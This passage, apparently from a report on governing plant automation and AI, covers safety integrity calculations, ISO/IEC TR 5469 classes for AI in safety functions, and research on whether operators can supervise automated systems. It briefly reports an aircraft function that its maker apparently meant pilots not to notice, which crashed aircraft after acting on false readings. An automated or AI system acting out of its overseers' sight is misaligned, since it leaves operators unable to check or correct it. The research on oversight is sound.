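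The safety function now has to be SIL 3. The requirement is ten times stricter because the operator had been stopping nine upsets in ten. This fits the nuclear regulators' argument that higher autonomy needs closer scrutiny, but changing other details of the example gives different results.

| Case | Upsets per year | Operator fails | Relief valve fails | Safety function may fail at most | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
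| Original plant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |
| Automation replaces the operator and earns no credit | 0.2 | No operator | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| The same, but automation also makes upsets ten times rarer | 0.02 | No operator | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |
| The operator stays, but automation makes upsets ten times more frequent | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3 |
| No operator, but the worst outcome is a spoiled batch, acceptable once in 100 years | 0.2 | No operator | 0.01 | No function needed | None |

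The principle that more autonomy needs stronger governance holds in the second row. In the third, the plant is as automated as in the second but needs no stronger safety function than before. In the fourth, the operator is still there but the plant needs a stronger safety function, which a company would miss if it looked only at the level of automation.

The third row is difficult to justify under IEC 61511. If the upset starts with a fault in the ordinary control system, the analyst may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, unless the company built that system to the standard's own requirements. Using 0.09 instead of 0.02 gives a limit of about 0.0011, at the strict end of SIL 2. A supplier's claim that its controller rarely fails would not be enough to justify a lower rate.

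The company could also replace the operator by adding an independent SIL 1 function alongside the original SIL 2 one. The standard allows several functions to share the required risk reduction, so the two together could match a single SIL 3 function. The added function could be a second pressure switch and valve, and the company would not have to supervise the new automation any more closely.

The operator's assumed failure rate is the least well-supported number in the calculation. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a low-integrity alarm function as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) reports that many practitioners struggle to decide how much risk reduction to credit to an alarm, and that some are very conservative. The draft of IEC 61508 allows a person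 to be part of a safety system but doesn't consider the human side in detail. If the operator in the illustration failed half the time, the original plant would already have five times the accident rate the company accepted.

Sometimes an analyst should give the operator no credit as protection. HSL points out that the method requires protection to be independent of control, but operators often do both jobs. At Texas City, the board operator was filling the column and relied on the faulty level reading to know how full it was, so an analyst could not have counted him as protection against overfilling. The analyst could not have credited the relief valves either, because the liquid escaped through them.

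### The trip that nobody approves

An emergency trip, which acts without human approval, is the clearest counterexample to a rule based on autonomy alone. Engineers rely on it to protect against the accidents they fear most, even though it ranks at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, above an AI that only recommends set points.

Engineers can rely on a basic trip partly because it is simple. It has one measurement, one limit and one action, so an engineer can list the ways it could fail. Lee and White prefer simple technology because it leaves as few unknown types of failure as possible. The designers also define the safe state in advance. Under IEC 61511, the plant normally stays in that state until someone resets the system, and people have a manual way to put it there, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the trip's own logic.

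Regular testing matters as much as the design. A trip can sit idle for years, so a stuck valve may go unnoticed until the plant needs it. The high-level alarm at Texas City had the kind of fault that a properly performed test is meant to find. Suppose a hidden fault disables the trip about once in 100 years and technicians test it every year. A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for six months on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, which just meets the limit in the illustration. If the plant tests only every two years, the figure doubles to 0.01 and the trip no longer meets SIL 2, even though its level of automation has not changed. More frequent tests would lower the figure, but they could not by themselves make every trip a SIL 3 function, because the standard also sets a minimum for spare hardware.

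Requiring human approval would make the trip much less reliable. If the trip could act only after an operator agreed, and the operator failed to respond in time one time in ten, it would work on 0.995 × 0.9 = 0.8955 of demands. It would fail on the other 10.45%, 21 times as often as before, and would no longer meet even SIL 1.

The one benefit of approval would be to prevent needless shutdowns. These can be costly, and every shutdown leads to another start-up, with the hazards that Texas City showed. IEC 61511 requires designers to set a maximum rate of false trips instead of requiring a person's approval. They must also check whether several safe actions could be dangerous together, for example if many vessels released gas to the same flare at once.

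A defender of the principle could reconcile it with this example by replying that the trip has automation without autonomy. But that reply doesn't help a company whose ladder ranks systems by how little people take part, as most ladders do. The trip is strictly governed because of what it prevents. An identical trip that only kept a product from overheating would have the same level of automation, but the plant might reasonably test it whenever convenient.

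### Keeping protection apart from control

IEC 61511 calls for trips to use different equipment from ordinary control loops, because control system faults are among the things a trip has to protect against.

Suppose the pressure loop, the alarm and the trip in the illustration all read the same sensor, and about once in 20 years it sticks at a normal value. The controller then lets the pressure rise, and neither the alarm nor the trip activates. The analyst can no longer multiply by 0.1 for the operator and 0.005 for the trip, because the fault that started the upset also prevents both from responding. Only the relief valve is left, so the accident rate is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, 500 times the target.

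Unless the company builds its control system to the safety standard, it must keep the control and safety systems separate enough that control faults don't compromise protection. The two systems may exchange information. If the failure of a sensor or valve would itself create a demand on the safety system, they may share that device only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Physical separation is not always enough, because a single cause can disable separate equipment. In the standard's example, whatever plugged a relief valve might also have blocked the trip's sensors. Using different kinds of equipment helps guard against such common causes.

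The ordinary control system can sometimes count as a protection layer, but the 2003 edition credits it with reducing risk by less than a factor of 10. An automatic response can therefore replace the operator's response to an alarm without raising the required SIL much. If an automatic response in a separate part of the control system failed 11% of the time, the trip in the illustration could fail up to 0.45% of the time and still be SIL 2. The response would get no credit if the fault that caused the upset also affected it.

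If one AI controls a column, diagnoses its faults and responds to its alarms, a single misreading of the situation could affect all three functions. The analyst should count the AI as one layer at most, and as no layer for upsets it causes. HSL warns more generally that the method suits complex systems poorly, because too many of their failures depend on one another. The more functions a plant connects through a single AI, the less reason analysts have to trust a risk estimate made by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

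### AI outside the safety function

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report notes that the established safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI by where a company uses it and by how well existing methods can verify it. The plant examples in the table are illustrations.

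| Usage level | Where the AI is | Possible example on a column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A model that decides when to trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model that looks for a drifting sensor |
| B1, B2 | Only in the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not | A program that proposes trip limits |
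| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller whose mistakes make trips more frequent |
| D | Outside, and isolated so that it has no effect | A forecast of next month's propane sales |

The Yokkaichi controller would probably be at level C. The column's trips don't depend on it, but it moves valves, and a bad move could create a demand on the trips. The AI in Lee and White's turbine example would also be at level C, because its maintenance cuts can lead to more reactor trips.

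An analyst assessing an AI at level C needs to know how often it will start a dangerous upset. The Yokkaichi AI had run for more than four years without causing a problem, which is a good record for a learning controller but weak evidence about rare events. A controller that caused an upset every 16 months on average would still have about a 5% chance of running for four years without one. To show with 95% confidence that upsets were no more frequent than the 0.2 a year in the illustration, it would have to run for 15 years without one. A cautious company would assume more frequent upsets until then, or set fixed limits that prevent the AI from making dangerous moves, as the engineers at Yokkaichi did.

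Autonomy matters when the team lists initiating events, the starting point for layer of protection analysis. For an ordinary loop, the list is fairly short: the valve sticks open or shut, or the sensor reads too high or too low. A system that chooses its own actions can start upsets that the team never listed. The consequence still determines how reliable the trip has to be, but the team may not know all the situations in which the trip will have to work.

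### AI inside the safety function

TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing safety standards, such as a simple linear model whose numbers they chose themselves. A learned model can also qualify if they can analyse and verify what it learned. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would do so. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III.

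At levels A to C, the report's example scheme allows class I under existing principles and class II with additional requirements, but has no accepted route for class III. Any class can be used at level D, because isolation makes the AI's behaviour irrelevant to safety. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D, because a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour it showed in testing.

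It is hard to demonstrate how reliable a learned trip is. Engineers can estimate how often a conventional trip will fail from the failure rates of its sensor, logic and valve, but a neural network can run perfectly on sound hardware and still give the wrong answer. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails on at most 0.005 of demands, a company would need about 600 representative upsets without one failure. For 0.0005 it would need about 6,000. If upsets happen once in five years, 600 of them would take 3,000 years, so nearly all the tests would have to use a simulator, and their value would depend on how well it reproduced a real emergency. Safety functions exist to handle rare but real cases, and TR 5469 warns that training can steer a model away from these and towards common ones.

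The report treats level of automation as a risk factor, alongside transparency, complex surroundings, deliberate attack, hardware and the maturity of the technology. It says that highly automated AI can behave unexpectedly in ways that are hard to detect and control. One remedy is a "supervisor", either a technical system or a person, that checks or approves the AI's decisions. But the report warns that a person may not reduce the risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, a driver takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly, unaware of black ice on the road.

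The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 brings these classes into the main standard. It covers class I software, and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no route for class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. Voting on IEC's final text (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

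TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC dropped its plan for a single document in May 2024 in favour of three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says the first part sets requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and for AI tools that help develop safety functions. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives application examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer companies with class II software to requirements that are not yet final. A plant that wants to use a neural network now can justify it much more easily if the network controls the column and the trip remains conventional.

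## Whether people can supervise a highly automated plant

Most scales of automation keep a person in charge at their middle levels, either to supervise the machine or to take over when it can't handle a situation. A safety analyst may assume that this person stops nine out of ten process upsets. Researchers have studied this role for more than 40 years and still disagree about whether more automation makes trained operators worse at it.

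### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic paper on this question and is mainly about process plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The people the designers trust least therefore get the hardest tasks. In many plants, as at Texas City, normal running is automatic, but operators handle start-ups and abnormal conditions manually.

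Taking over from an automated system takes skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new value smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. The skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or the operator's corrections. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust their two valves roughly 35,000 times a year, and the AI now does this. An operator who has to take the valves back will have had much less recent practice, and will probably have to do so when something else has gone wrong.

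Operators also need to know how the plant behaves and what it is doing now. Bainbridge argued that people learn a plant's behaviour by acting on it and seeing the results, and that they recall this knowledge less easily if they rarely use it. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same experience. Learning the plant's current state also takes time. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

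Monitoring an automated plant is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm isn't working, and at Texas City nobody did. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

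Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. The computer decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, which is why a company installs it and also why a person can't check each decision as it happens. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, the Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI could see that its moves were unusual but couldn't tell whether they were wrong.

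Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the condenser on the propane column slowly fouls. The pressure loop opens the cooling-water valve a little further each week, and the pressure stays at its set point. An operator who watches the pressure sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the loop can no longer respond. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for such unusual movements, and that they fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

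Her paper is an argument supported by a few studies. It doesn't estimate how large these effects are or show that they grow steadily from one level of automation to the next.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tried to answer that question with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task, or when it takes on a later stage. A program that diagnoses the fouled condenser and recommends a response has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses it.

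The experiments had measured different things in different units, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and then by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied if their difference in performance wasn't statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from +1, when performance always improves with more automation, to −1, when it always gets worse. With three conditions there are three pairs, so if the rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

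| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the process and the automation are doing and what is likely to happen next. More automation helps while it is working but makes things worse when it fails. Researchers usually call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall.

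The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result, and the others are less consistent. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance with more automation, and the other four found little or no such effect, or the opposite. Five experiments found that more automation reduced people's awareness of the situation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Some of the results on awareness were indirect, because the researchers counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as evidence that people had lost track of the situation.

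The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also helps select an action, where tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps operators aware of the situation. They concluded that no degree of automation improves routine performance without worsening performance after a breakdown, and that where it is important for operators to be able to take over, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

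If this result holds in plants, it matters for oversight because even software that only recommends an action has crossed the boundary. The NRC puts such software at level 2, where a person checks every recommendation. Gamer and Isaksson draw their main dividing line later, where the person stops being in active control. Software that only gives recommendations could therefore make a person less able to check them while the plant still counts as being under human control.

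However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −0.90 is their average. Both came from the Berlin group that included Onnasch and another author of the meta-analysis. This evidence justifies caution about recommendations but is too limited to set a boundary in a rule.

Ranking also discards the size of an effect. An operator who takes two seconds longer to respond and one who never responds can produce the same tau. A safety analyst therefore can't use the results to decide whether to assume an operator failure rate of one in ten or one in two.

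### Professional operators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the pattern applied to plants at all. Both run experiments in nuclear control-room simulators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. The table gives the results of those four.

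| Participants | Performance while the automation works | Performance after it breaks down | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel in a futuristic scenario | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |

Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no significant difference. Even the routine benefit appears in only one row of the table. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple tasks, but they object to applying it to complex work. A zero in the table is also weak evidence, because it means only that the experiment found no statistically significant difference, and small experiments often miss real differences.

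Jamieson and Skraaning had also reanalysed four older simulator studies, and they presented the results in 2018 in the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one of the studies, from 2009, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power. The operators, who had never worked with such automation, helped when something failed. The researchers expected them to lose track of the plant and found 17 probable cases of this in the data. After experts had examined each case, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

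In another study, from 1998, the two researchers tried to confirm how automated each of six scenarios had been. They counted how often, and for how long, controllers, protections and automatic programs had been active, then combined the figures in several ways. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. Researchers can't test whether performance falls as automation rises without knowing which scenario is more automated.

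The other two studies, from 2002, avoided this problem by varying how much of a written procedure the computer carried out. In the first, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, awareness or how they handled failures. They worked alone instead of in crews and didn't have to use the computer system. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and licensed operators in another, so this study is poor evidence about professional crews.

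### The experiment with licensed crews

The other study from 2002 became the centre of the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Eight crews of three licensed operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. In every scenario a valve failed to close, and the researchers measured how the crew dealt with the failure.

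The 2018 slides give test statistics for what appears to be the same experiment.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction as automation rises | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower after a failure | No significant effect | – |
| Task performance | Worse after a failure | No significant effect | – |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect | – |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better, F(3,63) = 2.68 | 0.11 |
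| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | Worse, F(3,63) = 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Operators' ratings of how far they were out of the loop | Worse | Worse, F(3,63) = 5.12 | 0.20 |

F compares the differences between the four conditions with the ordinary variation in the data. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation that the degree of automation explains once the analysis has removed other known sources. It follows from F and the two numbers in brackets. For cooperation, it is

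(3 × 14.69) / (3 × 14.69 + 63) = 0.41.

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a larger effect for awareness, 0.30, from a separate test for a steady trend across the four conditions. That test is reasonable because the lumberjack prediction is about a trend, but its result isn't comparable with the other two figures. The formula above gives 0.11 for awareness, so on the same measure the improvement in awareness is smaller than either of the problems the operators reported.

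In the experiment, the crews' measured performance didn't change detectably and their awareness score rose, but they felt less in touch with the process. The researchers put most weight on the first two results and concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

### Whether it was a fair test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They agreed that the field needed realistic studies and that their own meta-analysis had too few, but argued that this experiment hadn't tested their prediction.

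Their main objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns people who depend on automation that then breaks down or makes a mistake, whereas in the simulator a valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. Software that helps a crew manage faults could well help them deal with a stuck valve if it is working properly. A direct test would have made the software disappear, skip a step or recommend a wrong one.

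Skraaning and Jamieson later argued, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that such a definition of failure is too narrow. They reviewed aviation accidents and incidents in which the automation worked as designed but problems arose elsewhere in the system. For example, a faulty sensor can make sound software do the wrong thing. The same can happen in plants. At Texas City, a working level controller would have acted on the false reading. But widening the definition doesn't fully answer Wickens and colleagues, because the stuck valve didn't make the procedure software do anything wrong. The experiment therefore shows how crews handled a plant fault with the software's help, but not whether they would have noticed a fault in the software.

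Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. The researchers had asked operators which process values were important. But an operator who knows that a valve's position matters may not know whether the valve is open, and so may not notice that it has stuck. Operators also answered the questionnaire after each scenario, when the crew might already have worked out what had happened. This objection is convincing, so the reported rise in awareness is weak evidence that operators followed the process better while it was running.

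Eight crews is also a small sample. If automation doubled each crew's chance of missing a fault from 10% to 20%, all eight would still catch it about 17% of the time, so a perfect result wouldn't rule out a serious problem. Response times and performance scores give more information than whether a crew caught the fault, but the study would still have had trouble detecting a moderate effect. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so the crews had reason to expect one after the first, whereas in a real plant the first failure may come after years without any.

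The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether there was a trade-off between routine work and failures. Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own ratings deserved more weight. People can misjudge their performance, but these were licensed professionals reporting a problem the theory had predicted, and it would be odd to disregard them because a small experiment found no change in their response times.

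Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and didn't change their position. They are right that experiments on students can't establish how a trained crew will perform, and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the lumberjack effect in a realistic control room. But Wickens and colleagues correctly argue that the simulator experiment doesn't refute the effect, and they note that aviation accident reports often point to the same problems. Neither the meta-analysis nor the simulator experiment covers the case that matters most for governance, in which an experienced crew's reliable software makes its first serious mistake in years.

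### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation, an obvious remedy is to show them more of what it is doing. Engineers call this transparency, but they also use the word in an opposite sense. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, distinguishes "seeing into" automation, when its goals and actions are visible, from "seeing through" it, when it works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it.

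Hiding an automatic function from the people who operate the system can be deadly. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a sensor reading. According to Skraaning and colleagues, emails between the developers and the regulator show that Boeing intended pilots not to notice it. Two of the aircraft crashed after the function acted on false readings.

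Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the first kind of transparency in three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. In the first two, crews benefited from displays showing the activity of individual automatic devices, such as controllers, interlocks, and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays to show its activity, but the benefit didn't appear.

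The distillation column suggests a possible reason. If an interlock is blocking the feed, a display can show that the bottom valve is shut, and the operator knows at once what to do. If a program is on step 14 of a start-up, a display can show the step, but the operator still has to judge whether it is right for the current conditions. That takes knowledge of the whole procedure and the state of the plant, the kind of knowledge Bainbridge expected people to lose. This explanation is untested, and the third experiment also used a different kind of display from the first two, so the difference could come from the display, the automation or both.

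Research on AI agents in military command has given similarly mixed results. The leading design model recommends showing an agent's goals, its reasoning and the outcomes it expects. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this model and found that showing more information improved performance only some of the time and had little or no effect on awareness. Designers had also interpreted the model differently, even within the laboratory that created it, which makes the results hard to combine. Requiring an AI system to display its reasoning may help investigators after an accident, but this evidence doesn't establish that it makes operators better supervisors.

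Some evidence supports giving people information and leaving the action to them. Hall et al. (2023) compared three types of computer-based procedure for nuclear plants. They expected the more digital types to be easier to use, but the results only partly supported this. Some of the performance benefits came from procedures that showed plant readings but had no built-in controls.

### AI assistants and AI teammates

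Experiments on control-room automation are only beginning to address AI. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. Two of them, "consensual operation" and "high automation", gave the best combined results. The result agrees with the meta-analysis's finding that automation helps in routine work, and it doesn't support a general preference for moderate automation. The experiment varied how much the system did, but it didn't test an AI assistant. Vyas and Mercangöz tested AI agents on plant faults, but they put the agents in the operator's place, so their results don't show whether a person could supervise one.

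An experiment outside the process industry suggests that people may react differently when they think a machine is intelligent. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a 2021 study in which three-member teams used a remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. One member, presented as an AI, was a person following instructions who sometimes misunderstood requests on purpose. At other times, part of the display failed.

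When the display failed, the two real participants worked around it by giving each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, teams succeeded only if they kept repeating their request until it complied. Many gave up and moved on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants thought the mistake must be their own, because the AI should know the task better than they did.

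The participants were new to the job, and experienced operators might be more willing to trust their own judgement. Operators at Yokkaichi did question the AI's moves. But new operators hired after a plant installs an AI will have known the process only with the AI running it. If they assume its decisions are better than their own, their approval adds little protection, even at a level of automation where every action requires it.

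### Giving the supervisor a job that people can do

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person may have time to work out what has happened. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. She wrote that the process should not be built if engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. A level of automation that calls for human supervision doesn't distinguish between these cases.

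People who may have to take over from the automation need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If operators at Yokkaichi controlled the valves themselves for one hour in every eight and did as well as they had before the AI, its 40% saving in steam would fall to 35%. The company could weigh that loss against the value of keeping operators who can run the column.

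If hands-on control is impractical, operators can train on a simulator instead. A simple one can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Neither can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to include solving unfamiliar problems as well as following procedures. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated plants might need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. This supports a specific version of the rule that more autonomy needs stronger governance: as automation takes over more routine work, the plant has to replace the practice that work used to provide.

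A plant can also test whether operators catch the automation's mistakes, by having a simulated version give wrong recommendations or skip steps without warning. The plant would need 29 representative tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than one such mistake in ten. The tests would also have to be far enough apart, or use enough different crews, that nobody expects the next one.

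## Why many systems do not fit on one scale

A company can match its oversight to a system's level of automation only if the system has a single level. Long before AI agents appeared, people who designed, flew and approved complex machines argued that many systems have no single level, because one scale combines several things that vary separately.

### Three fields that turned away from levels

By 2012 the US armed services had spent considerable time and money defining levels of autonomy for drones and other unmanned vehicles, and had used the levels in development plans. The Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed this work and told the Pentagon to abandon it. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), explains that a vehicle can be at several levels at once because it performs many functions, some delegated to the computer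 and some not. The division of work also changes during a mission. Levels also draw designers' attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operators. The Board thought this had produced vehicles that coped badly with surprises and needed extra people to make up for their shortcomings.

Instead of levels, the Board proposed examining each design in three ways. Designers would ask which decisions the computer takes over from the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. They would also ask which decisions it takes over at the beginning, middle and end of a mission. Finally, they would check five trade-offs that added autonomy can upset. The table illustrates each for a distillation column.

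| Trade-off | What can go wrong | Possible example on a column |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions or ability to cope with surprises | The system becomes brittle | A controller runs so close to the purity limit that a small change in the feed spoils the product |
| Following a plan efficiently or checking that it still fits | The system is locked into the wrong plan | A start-up program keeps feeding the column although nothing is leaving the bottom |
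| Central or distributed action | Coordination becomes costly | One program changes the steam supply to three units, whose operators must agree on each change |
| Local or overall view | Too much data slows decisions | One operator receives the alarms from every unit |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | An AI saves steam today in a way that leaves more cleaning for the maintenance crew |

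The Board's example of the first trade-off was a drone programme that planners expected to keep 20 patrols in the air. Demand rose to 85 around the clock, more than the system was designed for, and a single patrol often needed 170 people to support it.

The Board called its framework a starting point and did not report any test of it. It wanted the military to use more autonomy and was not asking for tighter oversight. It thought that levels of autonomy added to commanders' fears of computers acting without limits.

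Several airlines reached a similar view through experience, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, aircraft makers, pilots and researchers. Their first policies defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy, but after using these policies in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy exists. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust control and flight management system separately and in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

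The group also questioned the common instruction that pilots who are confused about what the automation is doing should switch it all off. On some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic thrust on. Similarly, an operator who distrusts the column's temperature loop may want to take over that loop and leave the pressure loop running. Switching the whole column to manual would give the operator four more loops to handle during a problem.

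In oil drilling, a technical group on automation discussed two well-known scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, over five or six meetings. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, then asked a workshop in September 2014 whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Chapman told Jamieson, who was there, that the idea of levels was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

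These cases are less independent than they look. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, sat on both the Defense Science Board's panel and the aviation group. He also co-wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* with Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, an article prompted by the Board's report. The drilling story comes from an opponent of levels, and silence at one workshop is weak evidence. The airlines provide the best evidence because they changed their minds after using levels.

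### Functions that vary independently

The column's five control loops show why the airlines found no natural order. Each loop can be in automatic or manual, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible settings. One setting is clearly more automated than another if it has all the same loops in automatic and at least one more. There are 496 pairs of settings, and this test can rank only

3⁵ − 2⁵ = 211

of them. (In a ranked pair, each loop is automatic in both settings, manual in both, or automatic only in the higher one, and the subtraction removes the cases where the settings are identical.) In the other 285 pairs, or 57%, each setting has a loop in automatic that the other has in manual.

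Counting the loops in automatic would rank columns from 0 to 5, but the count would not show which loops are manual. Level 4 would include both a column whose operator adjusts only the reflux by hand and one whose operator controls only the bottom valve by hand, even though it was manual control of the bottom valve that contributed to the Texas City explosion.

The car industry's six levels compress far more than this. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the FAA counts the functions behind them. The three driving tasks are controlling speed, steering, and noticing and reacting to objects. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, each may or may not include checking whether conditions are suitable, and each can be split into deciding and acting. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 functional states. If designers could assign each one to a person or a machine, there would be 2²⁴, or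 about 17 million, ways to divide the work. Most would make no sense, but six levels still leave out a great deal. Level 1, for example, covers both cars that control only speed and cars that control only steering.

The car scale also excludes automatic emergency braking, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out. Two cars can therefore have the same level even if only one brakes by itself to avoid a crash. The NRC's AI levels have a similar gap, since a conventional reactor trip is at level 0.

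Kaliardos's most relevant evidence for governance is how the FAA approves an aircraft's design. Specialists may examine hundreds of functions, looking at how each one works, what it requires of the pilots and how it affects the others. They don't use automation categories, because these hide details the specialists need. Strict oversight of highly automated machines is therefore possible without a scale of levels, although it takes a lot of expert time.

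### One column in three conditions

A column's levels of automation also change while it runs. Suppose a predictive controller sets the reflux and steam during steady operation, the crew starts the column from a written procedure, and a trip cuts the steam if the pressure gets too high. The table gives each function's level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list, including during an upset when the cooling water fails.

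| Function | Start-up | Steady running | Cooling water fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom valve | 1: the operator follows the procedure | 8: a loop moves it and the operator can check | 8: the loop keeps working |
| Reflux and steam | 1: the operator sets them | 7: the controller sets them and reports each change | 1: the controller switches off and the operator takes over |
| Pressure | 8: a loop adjusts the cooling-water valve | 8: the same | 8: the valve is fully open and has no effect |
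| High-pressure trip | 7: ready to act and report | 7: ready to act and report | 7: cuts the steam if the pressure crosses the limit |

When the cooling water fails, the pressure rises and the pressure loop opens the water valve fully. The predictive controller is outside the conditions it was built for, so it returns control of the reflux and steam to the operator, who has to reduce the steam before the pressure reaches the trip limit. The column then has functions at levels 1, 7 and 8. The pressure loop is still at level 8, although it can no longer control the pressure.

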